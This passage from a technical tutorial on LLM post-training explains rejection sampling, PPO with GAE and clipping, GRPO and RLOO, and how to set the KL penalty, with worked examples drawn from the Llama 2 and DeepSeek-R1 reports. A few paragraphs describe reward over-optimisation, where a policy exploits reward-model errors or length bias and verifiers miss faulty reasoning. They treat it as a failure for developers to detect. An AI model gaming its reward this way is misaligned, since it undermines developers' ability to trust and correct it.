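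The drawback is that the small model trains on replies it might never have written itself. Some may depend on knowledge it lacks, and imitating them could teach it to assert things it doesn't know. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this distillation for future work, so there is no evidence on whether Meta's 7B and 13B models would have done better if trained on their own best replies.

### Forgetting how to rhyme

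Up to and including RLHF-V3, Meta trained each new version only on replies sampled from the previous one. The model improved overall but lost some abilities. For example, RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

According to Touvron and colleagues, each new RLHF version started again from the base model, so V3 didn't inherit V2's weights. An ability could survive only if the selected replies demonstrated it. If V2 rhymed a little less often than V1, or if the reward model's scores depended little on rhyme, V3 would have been trained on fewer good examples, and rhyming would have got worse with each round. This explanation fits the procedure, but Meta didn't test it.

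For later versions, Meta added the top-scoring replies from all earlier rounds to the training data. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures. They had noticed the loss of rhyming only by reading the outputs. A reward model's average score would probably not have revealed it, since few prompts ask for poems. Keeping the old replies requires only storage, though a developer should probably score them again with the newest reward model, which may rank them differently.

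### Filtering with a verifier

On tasks with a checkable answer, a rule or test can replace the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the largest well-documented case. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from the resulting checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 examples for a new round of SFT, more than twenty times the number Meta's annotators had written for Llama 2-Chat.

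DeepSeek used rules to check some answers and DeepSeek-V3 to judge others against a reference answer. It also removed responses whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because even correct responses can be unpleasant to read. The final dataset has about 395,000 mathematics examples, 211,000 coding examples, and about 10,000 each for logic and for other science and engineering subjects. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens.

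DeepSeek combined these with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. After this stage, scores rose on AIME, a mathematics competition (74.0 to 78.1), and Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark (25.6 to 44.8). They fell on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (28.2 to 24.9), and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark (91.9 to 86.4). DeepSeek credits the additional general and software-engineering data for the largest gains, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of filtering for correctness. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which successful responses from preliminary reinforcement learning runs are added to the SFT data.

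Filtering for correctness is closer to the statistical meaning of rejection sampling than best-of-n is, because the accepted responses follow the policy's own distribution, restricted to correct answers. If a share $w$ of the policy's responses to a prompt is correct, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the policy is $\ln(1/w)$, according to Beirami and colleagues' results. That is 0.11 nats for a prompt the policy solves 90% of the time, and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. Training on filtered responses can therefore change the policy most on hard prompts, but these also yield the fewest correct responses.

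Rejection sampling can produce a dataset with few responses to hard problems, as Chaudhry (2026) shows in *Is it RL or Data?*. He drew 192 responses to each of 100 number puzzles from Qwen3-4B-Base and kept every distinct correct one. About a third of the puzzles were hard for the model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses. Fine-tuning on this set hardly changed accuracy on hard test problems.

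Capping the number of responses per prompt reduces the imbalance. *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer code errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. These tie-breakers help because a pass-or-fail verifier gives clumsy and elegant correct answers the same score.

How much rejection sampling adds also depends on the model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 37.1% instead of 42.8% when researchers skipped this stage and went straight to DPO. A 27-billion-parameter model, which had started at 79.0%, lost only 0.8 points.

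### Learning only from winners

Rejection sampling discards the losing responses, so the model never learns directly what to avoid. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this on mathematics problems by comparing GRPO, which also uses incorrect responses, with an improved form of rejection sampling that limits the size of each update. Both methods drew four new responses per prompt at every iteration. Rejection sampling improved the model faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it.

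The reason appears to be a loss of variety. The policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, fell much faster when it trained on winners alone. Once the model gives nearly the same response every time, drawing four responses is little better than drawing one. The final difference was small, however. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain rejection sampling averaged 52.3% on three benchmarks, the improved method 56.1% and GRPO 56.3%. Xiong and colleagues also found that some losing responses do harm. A simpler reinforcement learning method performed considerably better when they removed prompts on which every response was wrong.

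Chaudhry found a much larger gap on his puzzles. With the same prompts and number of samples, GRPO raised the score from 67.3% to 78.8%, while rejection sampling raised it to 69.6%. But his version of rejection sampling sampled only once, from the base model, and trained on those responses for several epochs. In a separate comparison, three rounds of fresh sampling closed about 30% of the gap. The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model, and repeating an evaluation on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. Together, the two studies suggest that rejection sampling works much better when the samples come from the current policy. *WHALE* (2026) takes this furthest, drawing new responses from the updated model at every step and training only on those that pass.

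Discarding failed attempts is especially wasteful on long tasks, where most of an attempt may be sound. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge each step of failed attempts at software repairs. They trained on these attempts but left the faulty steps out of the loss, so that the model could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This raised the rate of solved problems by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when they used only successful attempts.

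### Replies the policy never gives

Rejection sampling can only select replies that the policy produces. If a good reply has a 0.1% chance per draw, 100 draws will include one less than 10% of the time. In Chaudhry's experiment, 5 of the 100 puzzles had no correct response among 192 samples, so they contributed nothing to training.

If every sampled reply to a prompt is bad, a verifier rejects them all and the prompt drops out of the training set. With a reward model, best-of-n still selects the highest-scoring reply, so the policy trains on the least bad one. A minimum score would prevent this, but it would also remove the prompts on which the model most needs to improve. For those prompts, the developer needs replies from another source, such as a stronger model or a human writer.

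### Copying the scorer's errors

The highest-scoring reply is often one whose reward-model score is too high. Suppose each score is the sum of a reply's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 16 replies averages 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. Reaching 1.77 with the noisy scorer takes 100 replies.

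Random errors in the reward model mostly waste samples. A systematic error, such as a preference for long replies, can grow with every round because each new policy is trained on the longest replies from the previous policy. With enough selection, true quality can fall while the reward score rises, which is called over-optimisation. A verifier can also miss faulty reasoning when the response reaches the right answer.

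Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second model, as a control, on replies picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on the highest-scoring replies does no better, the scorer isn't helping. The control matters because training on a model's own replies can help for reasons unrelated to their quality. Rejection sampling raised Chaudhry's model from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% when he sampled its answers at a temperature of 1. A GRPO run that rewarded any response stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%.

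## Fine-tuning by PPO

Rejection sampling fine-tunes a policy on its best replies and discards the rest. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses every reply, making good ones more probable and bad ones less so. Touvron and colleagues explain that a round of rejection sampling generates all its replies from the policy at the start of the round, while PPO generates each batch from the policy that the previous update produced. However, PPO samples only one reply per prompt, while rejection sampling samples many.

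### Text generation as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and eventually receives a reward. For a chat model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $y_t$ is the next token. Appending that token to the text gives the next state. The reply ends when the model produces a special end token, and the reward model scores the reply only after that.

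A reply of 250 tokens therefore earns a single number, and the algorithm has to work out which tokens deserve credit for it. It does this by estimating an *advantage* $A_t$ for each token, meaning how much better things turned out after that token than expected. The basic update, called a policy gradient, moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$g = \text{average of } A_t \, \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

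This raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

### Four models in memory

A standard PPO run needs a *value model*, or critic, in addition to the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. The value model estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The four models are often of similar size. Training updates the policy and the value model, while the other two stay frozen.

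At 70 billion parameters and 16-bit precision, each model's weights take up 140 GB. The policy and the value model need several times more, because training also stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Memory is already tight at much smaller sizes. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. With 6.9-billion-parameter models on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the team had to move the reference policy and reward model to CPU memory.

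### One iteration

1. The policy writes a reply to each prompt in the batch.
2. The reward model scores each reply.
3. The trainer subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Each token's reward is

$$r_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the reply. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

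4. The value model gives an estimate $V(s_t)$ for each position, and the trainer combines these with the rewards to get the advantages.
5. The trainer updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective, and updates the value model to predict the rewards better. It can take several steps on the same batch.
6. The trainer discards the replies, and the updated policy writes new ones.

### Estimating the advantages

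PPO usually computes advantages with a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), known as GAE. It starts from the surprise at each token, which is the reward received plus the change in the value estimate:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF normally sets it to 1. After the last token, $V$ is zero. The advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

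$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a three-token reply earns a score of 1.0, leaving aside the KL penalty. The value model predicted 0.2 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.4 before the third.

| Token | Value before it | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
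| 2 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final score minus the value model's estimate at that point. The result is unbiased but noisy, because the score also depends on every later token. With $\lambda = 0$, the value model's next estimate replaces the final score. The second token then gets a negative advantage because the estimate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the reply scored well. This drop correctly identifies a weak token if the value model's estimates are accurate, but if they are wrong, training lowers the probability of a good token.

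The choice of $\lambda$ matters more as replies get longer. For a token $k$ steps before the end, the final score has a weight of $\lambda^k$ in the training signal, and the value model's estimates make up the rest. With $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is about 7% at the start of a 53-token summary and 0.0035% at 200 tokens from the end. In a long reply, the training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's estimates.

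The value model learns by minimising the squared error between $V(s_t)$ and a target, usually $A_t$ plus the old value estimate. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the reward that followed. Huang and colleagues initialised their value model from the reward model, which helps because an untrained value model would give poor advantage estimates in the first updates.

### The clipped update

Generating replies is expensive, so a trainer wants more than one update from each batch. But after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the replies. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeating the basic policy-gradient step on the same data often changed the policy destructively. They proposed tracking how far each action's probability has moved,

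$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and maximising the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy sampled it and has 0.27 now, a ratio of 1.35. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.35 and 1.20. The minimum, 1.20, is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient and its probability gets no further push upwards. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.35 and −1.20. The minimum, −1.35, still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back down.

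| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.20 | No gradient |
| −1 | 1.35 | −1.35 | −1.20 | −1.35 | Lowers the probability |
| +1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.80 | No gradient |

Clipping thus stops a token's own update from pushing its probability further in the direction its advantage favours, but still allows updates that correct a move in the wrong direction. Updates for other tokens can still carry the ratio past 1.2. The ratio starts again from 1 with each new batch, so the policy can drift a long way over hundreds of iterations without much clipping. The KL penalty captures this drift because it measures distance from the reference policy.

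The limit is relative to a token's current probability, which holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping applies, but one with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Lambert's *Lecture 5* lists widening the upper limit among the common changes in recipes for reasoning models, because it lets the probabilities of unusual tokens rise faster.

The effect of clipping depends on the setting. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Those policies started untrained, while RLHF starts from a model that already writes well. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their RLHF runs, and that removing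 it did no harm.

DeepSeek kept the clipped objective but set $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage, which allows ratios up to 11. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low limit removes the gradient for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. DeepSeek made 16 updates from each set of samples, and its responses were far longer, so the policy could move further from the one that generated the samples.

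### Settings and running time for Llama 2-Chat

Meta's PPO settings resemble those of Huang and colleagues, but Meta trained for a much shorter time.

| Setting | Llama 2-Chat | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per iteration | 512 | 512 |
| Mini-batch size | 64 | 512 |
| Updates per iteration | 8 | 4 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$, constant | $3 \times 10^{-6}$, linear schedule |
| Clipping limit $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
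| $\lambda$ | Not reported | 0.95 |
| Iterations | 200 to 400 | About 1,950 |

Meta split each batch into eight mini-batches and took one step on each, so each reply was used in only one update. A full run used between 102,400 and 204,800 replies and made 1,600 to 3,200 updates. Meta decided when to stop by evaluating the model on held-out prompts. At 70 billion parameters, an iteration took about 330 seconds on average, so a run lasted 18 to 37 hours, much less than the months Meta spent collecting comparisons. The missing $\lambda$ makes the run hard to reproduce.

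Generating replies was the main engineering problem. Meta used Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which splits a model's weights across many GPUs and gathers them whenever the model runs. An update requires only a few gathers, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once. Generation needs a separate pass for every new token, and gathering the weights each time slowed it about twentyfold. Meta fixed this by copying the full weights to each node (a machine with several GPUs) before generation, then freeing the memory for the rest of the iteration.

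Generation still takes most of the compute in newer recipes, because reasoning models write much longer responses. Lambert reports that Ai2 used 5 to 14 times as much compute for generation as for training when it applied reinforcement learning to Olmo 3, and that its training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time.

### Details that can break a run

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, several of which involve the end token. Their reward model was trained to score a reply only at that token, and its outputs at other positions were meaningless and almost always negative. A reply that hits the length limit before it ends therefore has no valid score. They gave every such reply a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the limit. A related mistake occurs earlier, in SFT, where many developers use the end token as padding and then exclude padding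 from the loss, so the model never learns to stop.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, makes the same model give a token a different probability on each pass. PPO's probability ratio then differs from 1 even before the first update, and the KL estimate becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off at every stage.

They found whitening the rewards less important than Meta did. In their runs, whitening led to shorter summaries that won fewer comparisons, but it made little difference to the win rate among summaries of equal length. Meta had more reason to standardise the scale because its reward came from two separately trained models.

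### What to log

Huang and colleagues plotted the reward model's score, the KL divergence and the total reward (the score minus the penalty) as separate curves. A fuller log would cover these:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score and KL divergence | KL climbs steeply as the score rises | The policy exploits errors in the reward model |
| Reply length | Replies shrink suddenly or keep growing | The reward model favours a length, or short replies avoid the KL penalty |
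| Share of replies that end properly | The share falls | The length limit is too low, or SFT excluded the end token |
| Ratio before the first update | It differs from 1 | Dropout is on, or generation and training compute different probabilities |
| Share of tokens beyond the clipping limit | It jumps | The learning rate is too high, or the samples are too old |
| Value-model error | It is no lower than for a constant guess | The value model hasn't learned to predict the reward |
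| Entropy of the policy | It falls towards zero | The policy gives nearly the same reply every time |

Mismatched probabilities between generation and training are a common problem, because developers often run the two on different software. Lambert describes how the developers of the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 traced such a mismatch to low numerical precision in the last layer. They fixed it by running that layer in 32-bit precision.

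These curves are no substitute for reading the replies. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. Their total reward, which PPO is trained to maximize, was higher than in the other runs. But the policies had begun to run words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model.

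### Dropping the value model

A value model takes up memory, needs its own training and may predict badly. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, replaces it with a comparison among several replies to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of replies. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of in the reward.

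REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, is simpler still. It treats the whole reply as one action and updates the policy in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty. The baseline $b$ can be the average reward so far in training. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws several replies to each prompt and uses the average reward of the *other* replies as the baseline for each one. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of its tokens' logarithms, so here too each token has the same advantage.

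Suppose four replies to a prompt earn rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation 0.61.

| Reply | Reward | GRPO | GRPO without division | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.82 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.82 | −0.50 | −0.67 |

All three methods make A more probable and C and D less so, and leave B alone. Without the division, GRPO differs from RLOO only by a constant factor, here 4/3. The division matters when rewards are close together. If the rewards were 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, GRPO's advantages would stay the same, while the other methods' advantages would shrink to a hundredth. Small, possibly random differences in reward would then move the policy as much as large ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues proposed in their study of R1-Zero-like training, omits the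 division.

These methods don't have to generate more text than PPO. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, in batches of 512 responses, the same size as Meta's. A batch contained 32 questions with 16 responses each, so an update covered fewer different prompts. Besides the value model, the trainer can drop the reward model from memory if a rule checks the answers, and the reference policy if there is no KL penalty.

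Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether RLHF needs the components that PPO adds to simpler policy-gradient methods. They trained models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with reference replies from the datasets. The table gives win rates in percent. "Vanilla policy gradient" is in effect PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping.

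| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 4 replies per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings. This is the fairest comparison, since neither method needs more than one reply per prompt. REINFORCE also did at least as well as the vanilla policy gradient, which has a learned baseline for each token. Since a reply is scored only once it is complete, Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that RLHF gains nothing from treating each token as a separate action.

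The margin by which PPO lost on Llama should be treated with some caution. PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, which suggests that PPO had settled on very short replies and that better tuning might have helped. GPT-4 was the only judge, and the study didn't examine over-optimisation.

The comparison with rejection sampling comes closer to testing whether it helps to learn from the rejected replies as well as the best one. Averaged over the three settings, RLOO with two replies per prompt had a win rate of 61.3%, while rejection sampling with four had 59.5%. RLOO also lost less performance when Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to the rewards, since it doesn't depend on correctly picking the best reply.

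### DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO

DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, using the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source PPO software, but nearly matched it with $\lambda = 1$.

The gap at 0.95 is what we would expect from the weights $\lambda^k$. Solutions to mathematics problems often run to hundreds of tokens, so the training signal for the early steps came from the value model and hardly at all from whether the answer was right. The value model's task is also especially hard here. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a model reasoning at length may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial response gives little indication of the final answer.

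DeepSeek presents the result as a reason to prefer GRPO, which has no $\lambda$ to tune and no value model to store. The practical argument is sound, but the experiment covers only one model and one task, and it is mainly evidence against the default $\lambda$. Other results support this interpretation. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue runs, PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lambert notes that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 open replication of R1-style training, succeeded with plain PPO and $\lambda = 1$.

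### When a value model still pays

With $\lambda = 1$, the value model still supplies a baseline for each token, which can reduce noise. A good value model could also help separate correct steps from mistakes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points out that when a long attempt fails, methods without a value model penalise every token in it, including correct early steps. Because an ordinary value model has to produce its estimate in one pass, the paper proposes one that writes out its reasoning first. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability of earlier PPO runs to the way developers updated the policy, and reports that training is more stable when each update is small and low in variance.

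The most thorough comparison is by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, who made more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and varied the batch size and PPO's reliance on the value model. To keep that reliance steady as responses grew, they tied $\lambda$ to the response length $H$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

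With $\alpha = 1.5$, the final reward has a weight of at least 0.51 even at the first token of a long response, compared with 0.000045 when $\alpha = 0.1$.

PPO did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best PPO version scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which a 4-billion-parameter model used a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

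Wei and colleagues explain this by how well each method's update points in the direction that would really improve the policy. They approximate the expected cosine of the angle between the two directions as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures noise and $c$ is the cosine that remains once the noise has averaged out. Errors in the value model lower $c$, and no batch size can make up for that. Take a PPO run with $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and a GRPO run with $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With batches of 100, the cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. They are equal at 1,500, and at 10,000 GRPO leads by 0.95 to 0.80. Wei and colleagues checked the formula on simulated control tasks, where it predicted the measured cosines closely, but not on language models.

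The value model itself takes compute, so whether PPO uses less compute than GRPO depends on the batch size. In the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 and used about a quarter of the compute, 91 GPU-hours against 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO and used 18% to 29% less compute. A value model is therefore worth using when each attempt takes a lot of compute and the developer can run only small batches, which is more often true of agents than of chat.

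The conditions also favoured PPO in ways that a chat model's developer could not easily copy. Wei and colleagues trained the value model in advance and gave it information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the tests used to grade the task, but a helpfulness reward has no reference answer to provide. The terminal results also come from a single training run per setting. All the language-model tasks used checkable rewards, so the study leaves open how large a batch GRPO would need to match PPO under a learned reward model like Meta's.

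## Setting the KL penalty

PPO's clipping limits each update, while the KL penalty is meant to limit the policy's total drift from a reference policy. The penalty subtracts beta, a coefficient the developer chooses, from the reward for each nat of divergence from that reference.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, training maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

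$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy that maximises this has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Each reply keeps its reference probability, multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $R(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$, and substitute this into the objective:

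$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to matching a target distribution, which the reward, the reference policy and beta fix in advance. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this fact.

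Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. The worse one has a probability of 0.8 under the reference policy and a reward of 0, and the better one has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the better reply's weight becomes $0.2 \times e = 0.544$ and the worse reply's stays at 0.8, so the better reply's probability rises to $0.544/1.344 = 0.40$.

| Beta | Probability of the better reply | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
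|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

Lowering beta further changes almost nothing here, because the better reply already has nearly all the probability.

Only the ratio $R/\beta$ appears in the formula, so doubling both the rewards and beta gives the same policy. A value of beta therefore means little without the scale of the reward, which is partly why Meta whitened its rewards. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale the KL penalty. If the policy solves a problem half the time, a pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If it solves the problem one time in 16, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the same beta restrains the policy only about half as much relative to the original reward.

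### Which model is the reference?

For most chat models, the reference for the KL penalty is usually the SFT model, though people often loosely describe the penalty as a limit on drift from the base model. Measuring from the base model would penalize the policy for answering a question and then stopping, which SFT has just trained it to do.

Meta's "original policy" could be the rejection-sampling checkpoint that it then trained with PPO, or an earlier SFT model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no SFT stage, used the base model as its reference for only the first 400 steps.

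Some researchers also use "base" for whatever model they start from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures divergence from a "base" policy, which in its language-model experiments is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model Alibaba had already post-trained. Before comparing KL figures from two papers, it helps to check which checkpoint each one measures from.

### What a nat costs

PPO's per-token penalties add up over a reply. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the average log-ratio is 0.05, meaning that the policy makes a typical token about 5% more probable than the reference does. The log-ratios sum to 10 nats, so the whole reply is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference.

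At $\beta = 0.01$, a log-probability ratio of 10 nats between the policy and the reference model lowers the reward by 0.1. A whitened reward has a standard deviation of 1, so the policy can make a reply thousands of times more likely than it is under the reference model and lose only a tenth of a standard deviation. A gain of one full standard deviation would offset the penalty for 100 nats.

Meta set beta to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat and to 0.005 for the 34B and 70B versions, without explaining the difference. With penalties this small, the formula's optimum is an extremely concentrated policy, which a run of 200 to 400 iterations would be unlikely to reach. The learning rate and early stopping probably limited Llama 2-Chat's drift at least as much as beta did.

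DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001, which isn't directly comparable to Meta's 0.01 because the companies scaled their rewards differently and DeepSeek put the penalty in the loss. It did so because a penalty in the reward grows with every token and can discourage long responses, as *DeepSeek-R1* points out. A 10,000-token response with the same average log-ratio of 0.05 would accumulate 500 nats. At $\beta = 0.01$, that would subtract 5 points from the reward, while a correct answer earns only 1 point under a reward of 0 or 1.

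The easiest way to choose beta is to fix the scale of the reward, measure the average log-ratio and reply length in a short trial run, and calculate the penalty on a typical reply at several values of beta. If the penalty is tiny compared with the spread of rewards between replies to the same prompt, it will have little effect, and if it is larger than that spread, the policy will hardly learn. Between these extremes, the developer can train policies with a few values of beta and compare their quality at similar divergences. The reward model's score is a poor guide for this choice because a weaker penalty will nearly always raise it.

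### Replacing or averaging the reference

DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration and stability.

Replacing the reference means that the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each period rather than how far it moves in total. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, $m$ periods at $\beta$ give the same policy as training against a fixed reference with a penalty of $\beta/m$. Two periods with $\beta = 1$, for instance, multiply each reply's probability by $e^{R}$ twice, which gives the same policy as one period with $\beta = 0.5$. In the example above, the better reply's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.40 after one period, 0.65 after two and 0.9998 after ten.

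DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods. By this calculation, its coefficient of 0.001 would correspond to about 0.00004 with a fixed reference. Real periods probably end well short of the optimum, so the figure exaggerates the drift. But a penalty with a moving reference limits how fast the policy drifts without limiting how far it can go in total. The logged KL divergence also drops to zero at every replacement, so a developer who wants to know the total drift has to keep the original model and measure against it.

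A smoother alternative is to use a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. After each update, the trainer sets

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\eta$ is slightly less than 1. With $\eta = 0.99$, the reference reflects roughly the last 100 updates. If the reward keeps pushing the policy in one direction, the average follows at a roughly constant distance.

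Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, combined such a reference with a more precise KL estimate. Their method brought a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that could use a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. These figures combine the effects of both changes. Zhang and Ba also show that the moving reference becomes unstable if the learning rate and beta are too large together, because each correction overshoots and the gap between the policy and its average grows.

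### Two ways to estimate the divergence

Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled replies, and two estimators are common. For a sampled token, let $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the reference probability divided by the policy's. Then

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

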